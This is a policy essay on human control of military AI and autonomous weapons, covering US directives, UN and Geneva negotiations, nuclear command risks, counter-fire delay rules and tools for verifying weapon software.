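The most detailed published American rules on human control of weapons in general are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, so a captain can satisfy it by judging when to turn on a ship's automatic defences.

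The Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. It does not ban any particular weapon, as an official told Breaking Defense when the Pentagon revised it in 2023. The directive has more practical effect than the diplomatic statements because American officers and officials have to follow it, but the defence secretary can rewrite it without other countries' consent.

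On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the rules every year. The memorandum calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". Neither phrase guarantees a human decision about each use of force, since software can obey the chain of command while acting on orders given weeks earlier.

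A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, with concerns about a rapid update. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The 90-day deadline was 3 September, and it isn't clear whether the Pentagon met it.

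The definitions could matter as much as the rule about judgement. Just Security complained that people use "autonomous weapons" for very different things, including weapons under close human supervision. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software from sensor to shot as a weapon system, partly so that the armed forces can organise and train around it. That change could also bring battle management under the directive's reviews, which now cover weapons but not software that only recommends targets.

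### Declarations, summits and votes

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, covers decision-support software as well as weapons, a wider range of software than any other international text. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, but not China or Russia. Endorsing states agree to test their systems, to train users to understand the systems' limits and guard against automation bias, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration does not commit them to requiring human approval for any action. An early version included the promise of human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the final text of November 2023 left it out.

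The nuclear wording reappeared at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that included the wording. China attended but did not endorse the document. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration. The United States and China did not sign.

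In its June paper, Russia called the REAIM meetings "destructive", arguing that a small group would write rules there and impose them on everyone else. It prefers UN bodies that work by consensus, where it can block a text. Its votes against the General Assembly's resolutions on the subject weaken this objection, since every UN member can vote there.

The United States has moved closer to the Russian position in these votes. In 2024 it supported a General Assembly resolution on military AI. In 2025 it voted against a similar one, which passed by 167 votes to 5 and did little more than arrange three days of informal talks. The United States said the text risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralised control of the technology, according to Klare (2025) in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States and Russia also voted against that year's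 resolution on autonomous weapons, which 164 states supported. China abstained. In autumn 2026, 163 states supported the annual resolution, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty.

### Two more years in Geneva

The negotiations most likely to produce a binding rule take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal.

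Their review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Euronews published *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) the day before. According to the legal news service JURIST, the United States wanted voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing laws of war were enough. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it.

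The conference instead told its group of government experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will not decide whether it should be binding until the experts have finished drafting it. States made no firm commitment to rein in the weapons, according to the headline of the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules at once.

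The Swiss view is stronger than it first appears if the purpose is to prevent escalation between major powers. Supporters of a ban could write a treaty elsewhere without the United States and Russia, as other states did with landmines in 1997. That might discourage some uses of the weapons, but it would not bind the forces most likely to meet in a dangerous crisis. The consensus rule keeps those governments in the negotiations but lets them decide how little to accept. In a June paper, Russia had asked for the expert group to continue after 2026 and called restrictions premature, so it got much of what it wanted.

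On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states belong to the G20. But Burnham was warning about AI that improves itself without human direction, and none of the compact's four themes is specific to armed forces.

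### Warning, missile defence, cyber and counter-fire

The table compares what the main texts cover. "Yes" means that the text, binding or not, asks for some kind of human control or judgement.

| Text | Launch decision | Missile warning | Missile defence | Cyber response | Conventional counter-fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, 2024 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| US, British and French promise | Yes | Partly, through "informing" | No | No | No |
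| Resolution 80/23 | Yes | Yes, where it is part of NC3 | No | No | No |
| Pentagon directive | Separate policy | No | Yes, but some defences skip senior review | Excluded | Yes |
| Political Declaration | General good practice | General good practice | General good practice | General good practice | General good practice |
| Geneva talks | No | No | Undecided | Unlikely | Undecided |

Early warning is the most important gap in the nuclear promises, because governments are interested in using AI for it. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), published by the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network. She found that American, Chinese and Russian sources all discuss AI for early warning, for supporting commanders' decisions and for targeting. Some Russian sources also mention planning retaliation. A government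 would still be keeping the promise in the US–China statement if it combined data from all its sensors into one AI assessment, adopted launch on warning and left its president three minutes to approve or reject a launch.

For *missile defence*, the Pentagon's directive is least demanding where operators have the least time. Weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed ship against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt from the senior review if they target objects rather than people and an operator can intervene. The exemption makes sense for a Phalanx gun, but Patriot was also meant to be targeting objects when it killed three airmen in 2003.

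Golden Dome's orbital interceptors would not qualify for that exemption, because they would defend a whole country. If they chose their own targets, they would need the senior review, although the deputy defence secretary can waive it for urgent military need. General Guetlein's assurance about human control in peacetime is a non-binding statement of intent.

The directive excludes cyber capabilities. The closest international standard is one of eleven voluntary norms that UN members endorsed in 2015. Under it, states that suffer a cyber incident should consider all the relevant information, including the wider context and the difficulty of establishing who was responsible. A program that strikes back within a second can hardly do that, but the norm does not forbid such programs or require a person to approve the reply. Diplomacy on cyber security has at least kept the major powers involved.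 The United States' *Explanation of vote* from 2025 records that the country was pleased to join the consensus on that year's resolution about the UN's cyber talks, though it voted against both AI resolutions in the same session.

*Conventional counter-fire* falls under the Pentagon's rule on human judgement, and a Geneva instrument might cover it too. But the Geneva talks mainly concern the laws of war, which protect civilians and limit how armed forces fight. A weapon can be used legally under those laws and still start a war. In Altmann and Sauer's drone-swarm example, the first shots might hit only other drones, which are lawful targets.

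The ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restricting the rest. Anti-missile guns and drones that attack other drones could remain legal. The restrictions would include limits on where and for how long the permitted weapons operate, which Russia also lists among its methods of human control. In a crisis, these limits could keep two automated forces out of each other's range, even if nobody supervised each shot.

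## Can an agreement cover an AI decision loop?

An agreement could cover the parts of a decision loop that other states can see. They can track ships, count satellites and see whether a fleet held its fire after an incident. They can't see whether a person or a program will give the order to fire, and a state can switch between the two within seconds. The most promising rules are therefore those a state would want to follow even if its rival cheated, such as keeping software from launching nuclear weapons. Requiring a long delay before returning fire at close range is much less promising, because a force that waited while its rival cheated could be destroyed.

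### The same launcher in two modes

Photographs would not show whether a Patriot battery was in automatic or manual mode, because the radar and launchers are the same in both. Nor would they distinguish a server that only blocks intruders from one that also breaks into their networks. The ABM Treaty could be verified by satellite because the radars it limited took years to build. Nobody could check whether missiles had been de-targeted, meaning no longer aimed at their targets, and crews could reverse the change in minutes. A weapon's mode switch has the same problem.

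Nuclear weapons inspectors take physical measurements that trained experts can compare with an objective standard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that there is no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in AI before it happens. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks can't yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

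Showing the software to inspectors could also help the other side plan an attack. Suppose an inspector confirms that a ship's defences wait 20 seconds before firing at an unidentified aircraft. The inspector's air force then knows how long its aircraft have before the ship fires. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe this as a general obstacle to arms control, because the access that reassures one side can also show it where the other is weak.

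Vaynman and Volpe identify two features that make a technology hard to control: outsiders can't tell permitted uses from forbidden ones, and the technology is deeply embedded in legitimate activity. Daley (2026) applies both to AI in *Proving the Negative*. Missile silos are easy to control on both counts. A fermenter is hard to control because it can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Battle-management software is probably harder still, because the program that fires a ship's weapons automatically may also track aircraft and prevent friendly fire.

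Lamberth and Scharre (2023) concluded in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a total ban on military AI was unworkable, but that states could prohibit particular uses if they defined each ban clearly and could check each other's compliance.

### Six possible rules

Five questions help sort the proposals. Could both sides define the rule well enough to recognise a breach? Could they observe one? How long would breakout take? Who would gain by cheating? Would the rule still help if only one side followed it? If so, it needs no inspectors, which makes up for weak answers to the other four questions.

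| Rule | Definition | Can the other side observe it? | Breakout time | Who gains by cheating | Helps if one side complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automated nuclear launch | Fairly easy if narrow | Hardly at all | Unknown, possibly short | Mainly a state that fears losing its leaders | Yes |
| No automated response against NC3 or warning satellites | Needs a list of targets | Only after an attack | Seconds | A state planning a first strike | Yes |
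| Minimum delay before counter-fire | Easy at sea, hard for drones | Only during an incident | Seconds | Little at long range, a lot at close range | Yes at long range |
| Limits on interceptors in orbit | Fairly easy | Yes, mostly | A month to several years | The first side to deploy | Partly |
| Incidents agreement for autonomous systems | Easy for conduct | Yes, crews see breaches | None | Nobody gains much | Somewhat |
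| Agreed pauses and direct lines | Easy | Yes | None | The side that needs time to regroup | Rarely |

### Nuclear launch and nuclear command

Washington and Beijing agreed on the principle behind the first rule in 2024. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that their statement does not cover AI inside the command system.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a narrower agreement, that AI should not launch *major* strikes on its own, and adds that neither side has explained how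 this will work. The wording matters because Bessent's version could cover a Phalanx gun shooting at an incoming missile, while the narrower one would not.

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, in which experts have worked on defining terms. The dialogue has so far produced two parallel glossaries, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* on the American side and a Chinese one. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported that the two sides had no agreed version, and that "meaningful human control" was missing from the American terms. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who takes part in the dialogue, wants a shared definition so that the two governments can't use the same words for different amounts of automation.

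A rule for nuclear launch could avoid the general phrase and say that no launch order goes out unless an authorised person sends it after the attack has begun. That would exclude the automatic version of Perimeter, which a leader would have switched on beforehand, but would allow a duty officer in a bunker to make the decision.

No outsider could verify that a state keeps people in the decision, but a cheater would gain little. A secret automatic system deters nobody, and a government that announced one would be admitting the breach. The state most tempted to cheat is one that fears losing its leaders in a first strike, and it could reduce that fear with more command posts. Keeping people in the decision also protects a state from its own false alarms, whatever its rival does. This may be why John Shanahan, a retired American general, sees a growing international consensus on the practice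 in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025).

The second rule would stop software from attacking the other side's nuclear command network without a human decision. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes two versions, which Brookings published together in September as *Advancing human control of military AI*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim would struggle to tell an accident from an ordered attack. Jiang proposed a ban on autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems, along with protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

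To follow such a rule, software needs a list of what it must not attack. Early-warning satellites are few and their orbits are well known, so they are easy to list. Ground-based radars and communications links are harder to list because many also serve conventional forces. A state might list an ordinary air-defence radar to protect it. It might also leave a secret command post off the list, because naming it would help an attacker find it.

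A government planning a disarming strike would ignore the list, so the rule offers no protection against a deliberate attack. It does make targeting software less likely to destroy a warning radar for its role in guiding air defences. Each side would want to avoid that mistake in a conventional war even if the other made no promise. Each could build its list from its own intelligence and tell its rival that the list exists without showing it.

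### A delay before firing back, minute by minute

In the earlier example, two fleets are 100 kilometres apart in a crisis. Each fleet has 40 anti-ship missiles that fly at 300 metres a second, so a missile takes 5 minutes 33 seconds to arrive. A ship can fire one missile a second, and drones overhead detect a launch within ten seconds. Then a faulty launcher in fleet A fires a single missile at fleet B.

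The rule in the right-hand column requires each fleet to wait three minutes after detecting an attack before firing at the ships that launched it, but allows it to shoot down incoming missiles immediately.

| Minutes and seconds | Automatic counter-fire | Three-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A's faulty launcher fires one missile | The same |
| 0:10 | B's software detects the launch and chooses targets | B's defences track the missile, but its own missiles stay locked |
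| 0:15 | B starts firing all 40 missiles | A's crew sees that a launcher fired without an order |
| 0:25 | A's software detects them and starts firing its remaining missiles | A's captain tells the fleet commander |
| 1:05 | Both fleets have nearly empty launchers | B has still detected only one missile |
| 2:00 | The commanders learn what has happened | A's commander announces an accident and says that no more missiles are coming |
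| 3:10 | About 80 missiles are in flight, all of them more than a third of the way to their targets | The delay ends, and B's commander decides whether to fire |
| 4:30 | B's ships see the first missile come over the horizon | The same, and they try to shoot it down |
| 5:33 | The first missile arrives, with about 80 behind it or flying the other way | One missile hits or misses |

The delay gives B's commander evidence that was not available at ten seconds. A fleet that meant to win by surprise would hardly fire one missile and then stop for three minutes. Petrov reasoned the same way about five missiles in 1983. B doesn't have to believe A's announcement, because the drones show that nothing followed.

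B also gives up very little. Its missiles are safe until A's arrive, and it needs 40 seconds to fire them, so it could wait until 4:53 and still use them all. Firing at 0:15 would not have stopped a real attack either, because A would have emptied its launchers long before B's missiles arrived.

A three-minute delay works only if the fleets are far enough apart. From 20 kilometres away, the same missile arrives in 67 seconds. After ten seconds for detection and 40 for firing, B could wait only 17 seconds before it began to risk losing missiles. Against a missile that flies a kilometre a second from 100 kilometres away, B could wait 50 seconds. A three-minute rule would be reckless in either case, and if it were published, an attacker would know how long it could expect to go unanswered. A workable agreement would have to tie the delay to the range, or keep the fleets apart.

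The rule is fairly easy to define for ships, since shooting at a missile is different from shooting at the ship that fired it. It doesn't work for a small armed drone, which is both weapon and launcher. In peacetime, nobody could observe whether a fleet's software contained the delay. In the incident, A's drones would record whether B fired at 0:15 or waited, so a breach would be obvious, but only after it was too late to prevent.

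At long range, the rule helps even if only B follows it. A runaway exchange requires each side to react to the other, and A's software has nothing to respond to while B holds fire. In Schelling's terms, the product of the two reactions is zero while either one is zero. A navy could therefore adopt the delay on its own wherever it has enough distance.

States may still refuse such an agreement. CNAS (2022) summarises research by Sean Watts, a scholar of the laws of war, who found that weapons offering dominance have been hard to regulate. Commanders who believe that speed wins battles will not easily give up three minutes, even if the arithmetic shows that they are worth little at 100 kilometres.

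A delay on cyber operations would apply only to entering someone else's network. Blocking traffic and isolating infected machines could stay automatic. A defender that has already shut the intruder out usually loses less by waiting an hour than a ship would by waiting a minute, although it may lose the chance to trace the attacker. Jiang particularly worries that one country's defensive AI could respond to suspicious cyber activity and the other country could retaliate before anyone understands what happened.

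### Interceptors in orbit

Some hardware is of little use without automation, so limiting the hardware also limits the automation, and inspectors don't need to read the code. Interceptors in orbit are the clearest example, because they have only a minute or two to act.

Other states can track satellites and see a test against a missile under power. They might mistake a single interceptor for an ordinary satellite with a lot of fuel, but several hundred that manoeuvre and have no commercial purpose would be hard to explain. A ban is also easier to define here, since it could cover any object that had struck a missile in a test and any other of the same design.

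Breakout time depends on what a state has already tested and stored. In the earlier calculation, 200 interceptors were needed if each could fire 30 seconds after a missile launch. If a rocket carried 20 interceptors, ten rockets could put them all in orbit. A country that had already tested and stored the interceptors, and launched a rocket every three days, would need a month. A country that had never tested an interceptor in flight would need years. The most useful limit would therefore cover testing. Golden Dome's flight tests begin in 2027.

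The United States has little reason to accept such a limit now, while it is paying companies to build the interceptors. A ban would also benefit Russia and China while denying the United States a weapon it wants for use against smaller states. A cap that allowed enough interceptors to face a few missiles would be easier to negotiate, but those interceptors, like the defences the ABM Treaty limited, might still stop part of a weak retaliation.

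### Incidents, pauses and telephone calls

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement. The new agreement would be a forum for sharing information about deployed military systems that use machine learning, perhaps built on existing US-China talks about maritime incidents.

Such an agreement could keep the old rules about distance and mock attacks and add a few for machines. States could announce areas where uncrewed vessels were operating, or agree on a signal to show that a vessel has no crew. They could also agree on how a warship should treat a drone that does not answer the radio, so that silence does not count as hostility, as it did with Iran Air Flight 655. Crews would notice most breaches, and a state that cheated would gain little.

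The annual review meetings would change, however. When a captain sailed too close, an admiral could explain what the captain had meant to do. An officer whose drone did something strange might not know why, or might refuse to say because the answer would reveal a weakness. But a navy that accepted a complaint could correct every copy of the software, whereas it cannot correct every captain.

An agreed pause in firing would copy the five-second trading halt that ended the 2010 crash. No authority could order both forces to stop, so they would need a trigger that each could see, such as the first weapon to strike a ship, and would then hold fire for ten minutes. A breach would be obvious. But stopping would hurt the side that was winning, and its opponent could use the time to move its launchers. A pause is easiest to accept before either side has gained anything, so it would have to come early.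 A government that paused alone would be taking a large risk.

*Direct lines* are further along than any other measure for AI. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House said the United States and China would start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent was still describing the channel as a plan on 10 November, and the talks were also to cover how to assess advanced models before release. Neither government has said whether the channel would carry messages between fleets. Jiang has asked for a separate military hotline for AI incidents.

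Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, calls these steps confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they include no verification or enforcement and would not change the balance of AI power. That makes them easier to agree on, but it also means they work only if the other side answers. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused American calls about the balloon that had crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days.

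In the naval incident, A's commander has three minutes. If B's staff need permission from the capital to take the call, B has to judge from its drones alone. An agreement could partly address this by letting commanders send a few prepared messages, such as "that launch was an accident", without waiting for political approval. The receiving side would not have to reply.

### What the checking tools can prove

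Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, set the practical standard that verification should reveal a militarily significant breach early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheater its benefit. Verification can meet this standard for a radar under construction, but not for a change in an AI system's operating mode, because no inspector can respond within seconds. Tools for checking software can still discourage cheating and establish afterwards what happened.

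Mittelsteadt (2021) argues in *AI Verification* that inspectors don't need to see a whole weapon. A drone, for example, has separate subsystems for navigation, fuel, communications and weapons release. The owner would open only the parts involved in using force, which Mittelsteadt calls *verification zones*. The rest would stay closed as *quarantine zones*, and inspectors would assume that they contained AI. Inspectors would then trace the path of the command to fire. The drone would pass if the command could come only from an open zone with a human source, and fail if it could come from a closed zone.

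A checkpoint between the zones could, for example, accept target coordinates from an AI program but block its command to fire. The checkpoint would be a short program, much easier to inspect than the software behind it, but sending every instruction through one point could slow the weapon down.

Owners can physically separate the AI computer from the weapon by leaving out the wire between them. A *physical interlock* of this kind, or a key that a person must turn, shows that software alone cannot fire the weapon while the interlock is in place. Breakout time is the time it takes to connect the wire. An interlock inside a sealed compartment that takes a day to open would be much more reassuring than a switch on the console. But many weapons were not built in separable parts, and Mittelsteadt expects states to make these changes gradually, as they build new systems.

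Inspectors could also look for AI chips, which Mittelsteadt suggested as a quick first check. This check has become less useful because ordinary processors increasingly include circuits for AI. It would also do little to verify most of the rules above. Patriot and Phalanx could fire automatically decades ago without machine learning, so a weapon with no AI chip may still have no human in its decision loop.

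A *hash* helps show whether code has changed. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and changing one letter of the file changes the string completely. Mittelsteadt's example is the Book of Genesis, whose 39,808 words become 64 characters. Recovering the file from the string is practically impossible. An inspector who keeps the hash can return a year later, compute it again and see whether the code is the same, without taking a copy of it.

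A matching software hash proves less about a decision loop than it seems to. The program in an Aegis ship contains both the manual and the automatic modes, so its hash stays the same when the crew switches between them. Yet every legitimate software repair changes the hash. Mittelsteadt suggests fitting weapons with a device that periodically broadcasts the current hash, but regular broadcasts would reveal a warship's position to its enemy.

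Hashes may be more useful as *commitments*. Each navy could hand over a hash of its counter-fire rules before a crisis, then reveal the rules after an incident, perhaps to a neutral panel. If the panel hashed the revealed rules and got the same result, it would know that nobody had rewritten them after the event. Each navy would need to add a long random number to its rules before hashing them. Without it, if the only secret were a delay of between 1 and 600 whole seconds, a rival could hash all 600 possibilities and quickly find the match.

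A *tamper-evident log* applies the same idea to events. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry makes every later one wrong. If the other side regularly gets a copy of the latest hash, the owner can't rebuild the whole chain undetected. Such a log could show when a warning arrived, what the software recommended and when somebody approved it. It could also give some evidence about a human role. If an officer approved 300 targets in an hour, the log would show an average of 12 seconds each, which suggests the review wasn't careful. But a log can't show what the officer was thinking, or prove that a person and not another program pressed the key.

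The more recent proposals mostly concern the development of advanced AI, though several of their tools could apply here. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests saved logs, interviews with staff, and an AI reviewer that reads secret code and reports only whether it complies. Such a reviewer would in principle be ideal for a delay rule, since the inspecting side would learn only that the software waits. Each side would have to trust the reviewer even though the other might try to fool it, and a hash would have to show that the code it read was the code on the ship. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds protection for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to report that a navy has a second, undeclared set of rules.

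*Witnessed exercises* would test conduct directly. European states have invited foreign observers to large manoeuvres since the 1980s. Observers on a ship or in a command post could watch the crew face a simulated attack and wait out the delay. They would learn that the crew can follow the rule and has practised it, which is useful because crews tend to do in battle what they did in training.

| Tool | What it can show | What it leaves open |
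|---|---|---|
| Physical interlock | Software alone could not fire while it was in place | How fast the owner could remove it |
| Hash of inspected code | Nobody has changed the code since the inspection | Which mode the weapon is in |
| Committed hash of rules | Nobody rewrote the rules after an incident | Whether the weapon was using those rules |
| Tamper-evident log | When each command came and in what order | How much judgement the person exercised |
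| Witnessed exercise | The crew can follow the rule and has practised it | What it would do in a war |

All of these tools apply only to weapons that the owner has declared. Early nuclear inspections had the same limit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that they concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although the weapons programmes were all discovered or ended before they produced a bomb. Hidden software would be harder to find, because a copy fits on a memory stick, whereas a nuclear plant needs buildings and uranium.

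### The sceptics' case

In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell a test from an earthquake. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept and, as Daley points out, was not derived from seismic measurements. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

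Daley thinks that with AI the disagreements will make each other worse. A state that fears spying gives inspectors less access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to that doubt and demand stricter checks, which need more access and revive the fear of spying. Better AI doesn't break the cycle, because analysis that is better at finding cheating also extracts more secrets from the same data. Before handing over logs, a government also has to consider what a rival's future software might extract from them.

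Daley's example is an agreement to declare very large AI training runs, which is much easier to cover than a weapon's decision loop. Such runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and they take time to finish. A finished program that decides whether a ship should fire can run on a computer inside the ship. Limits on training would not apply to it, and outsiders may be unable to see it.

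Daley's remedies would slow the cycle but not end it. Inspectors' tools should separate the answer the inspectors need from all other information, and the inspected side should be able to see what the tools collected. The two sides should also test the methods together before they negotiate. Scientists from many countries spent two decades jointly testing ways to monitor nuclear tests, and the treaty that followed used their work. Navies could start by testing whether interlocks and logs for decision loops work as their inventors hope, using retired weapons whose weaknesses no longer matter.

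### When restraint needs no inspector

The best reply to the sceptics is that armed forces want control for their own reasons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argued, about early warning, that leaders who want to control escalation have little reason to hand decisions over to machines. To the extent that this is true, they will show restraint without outside enforcement.

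In the worked game on striking first, firing on a false alarm loses 60, and fast retaliation cuts the loss from a real attack by 30. Automatic firing therefore reduces expected losses only if real attacks are more than twice as common as the false alarms that would trigger it, assuming that a crew with more time would catch those false alarms.

In the earlier example, the warning system gave about a thousand false alarms for each real one in peacetime, so no sensible government would automate. In a severe crisis it gave about ten real alarms for each false one, and automating would look sensible. Restraint that is strong in peacetime can therefore disappear in a crisis, when it is needed. Players in the wargame on nuclear command behaved much like this when they learned that their systems were vulnerable.

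An agreement could make it harder for a government to act on the temptation to switch to automatic fire. If the switch required opening a sealed compartment and fitting a part, which took a day, a government could not complete it during a brief panic. But it might order the work as soon as a crisis began, and a rival that noticed could take it for preparation to attack. Interlocks would have to take longer to undo than a panic lasts, and their maintenance would have to be routine enough not to alarm a rival.

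The self-interest argument is strongest for nuclear forces. It is much weaker for a missile battery or a cyber defence under attack, whose commanders gain more from speed and have less time to consider the wider war. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that AI in the nuclear field may offer more room for agreement than other AI or nuclear questions. It also expresses doubt that anyone can rebuild the old treaty system among three major nuclear powers. China's foreign ministry at least has a single department, for arms control, that handles both AI and nuclear weapons, whereas several agencies share the subject in Washington.

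### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative has proposed fail-safe reviews, which a state can carry out without anyone else's agreement. These are regular, independent examinations of a country's nuclear forces and the systems around them, meant to make accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use as unlikely as possible. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN. The Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for every nuclear-armed state to hold reviews that take account of AI.

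In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Isabelle Williams argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough if that person has to rely on AI assessments. AI is also used in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, which shape what leaders believe before any warning arrives. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, described AI as integral to the command's mission, according to the same paper. A rule that covers only the launch order would not restrict these uses.

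Reviewers could once assume that equipment mostly behaved as designed and that engineers could test it thoroughly. Williams doubts that either assumption still holds. She also notes that the people who build advanced AI rarely understand nuclear operations, while nuclear officers rarely understand the AI, so a review would need both groups. One practical task, which requires no access to another country's code, would be to follow each piece of warning data from the sensor to the president and mark every point where a model changes it, especially any model that handles both satellite and radar data and so undermines the two-sensor rule.

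A review reassures a rival only if the rival hears about it, but most of the findings would have to stay secret. Governments could publish the questions they asked and confirm that they had fixed the problems they found. They could also compare methods without describing their own faults. *AI and Nuclear Command*, in the November 2026 issue of the Arms Control Association's magazine, argues that cooperative agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into working safeguards. Two states that had each completed a review would know much better which safeguards they could promise and which ones their own forces were not yet following.
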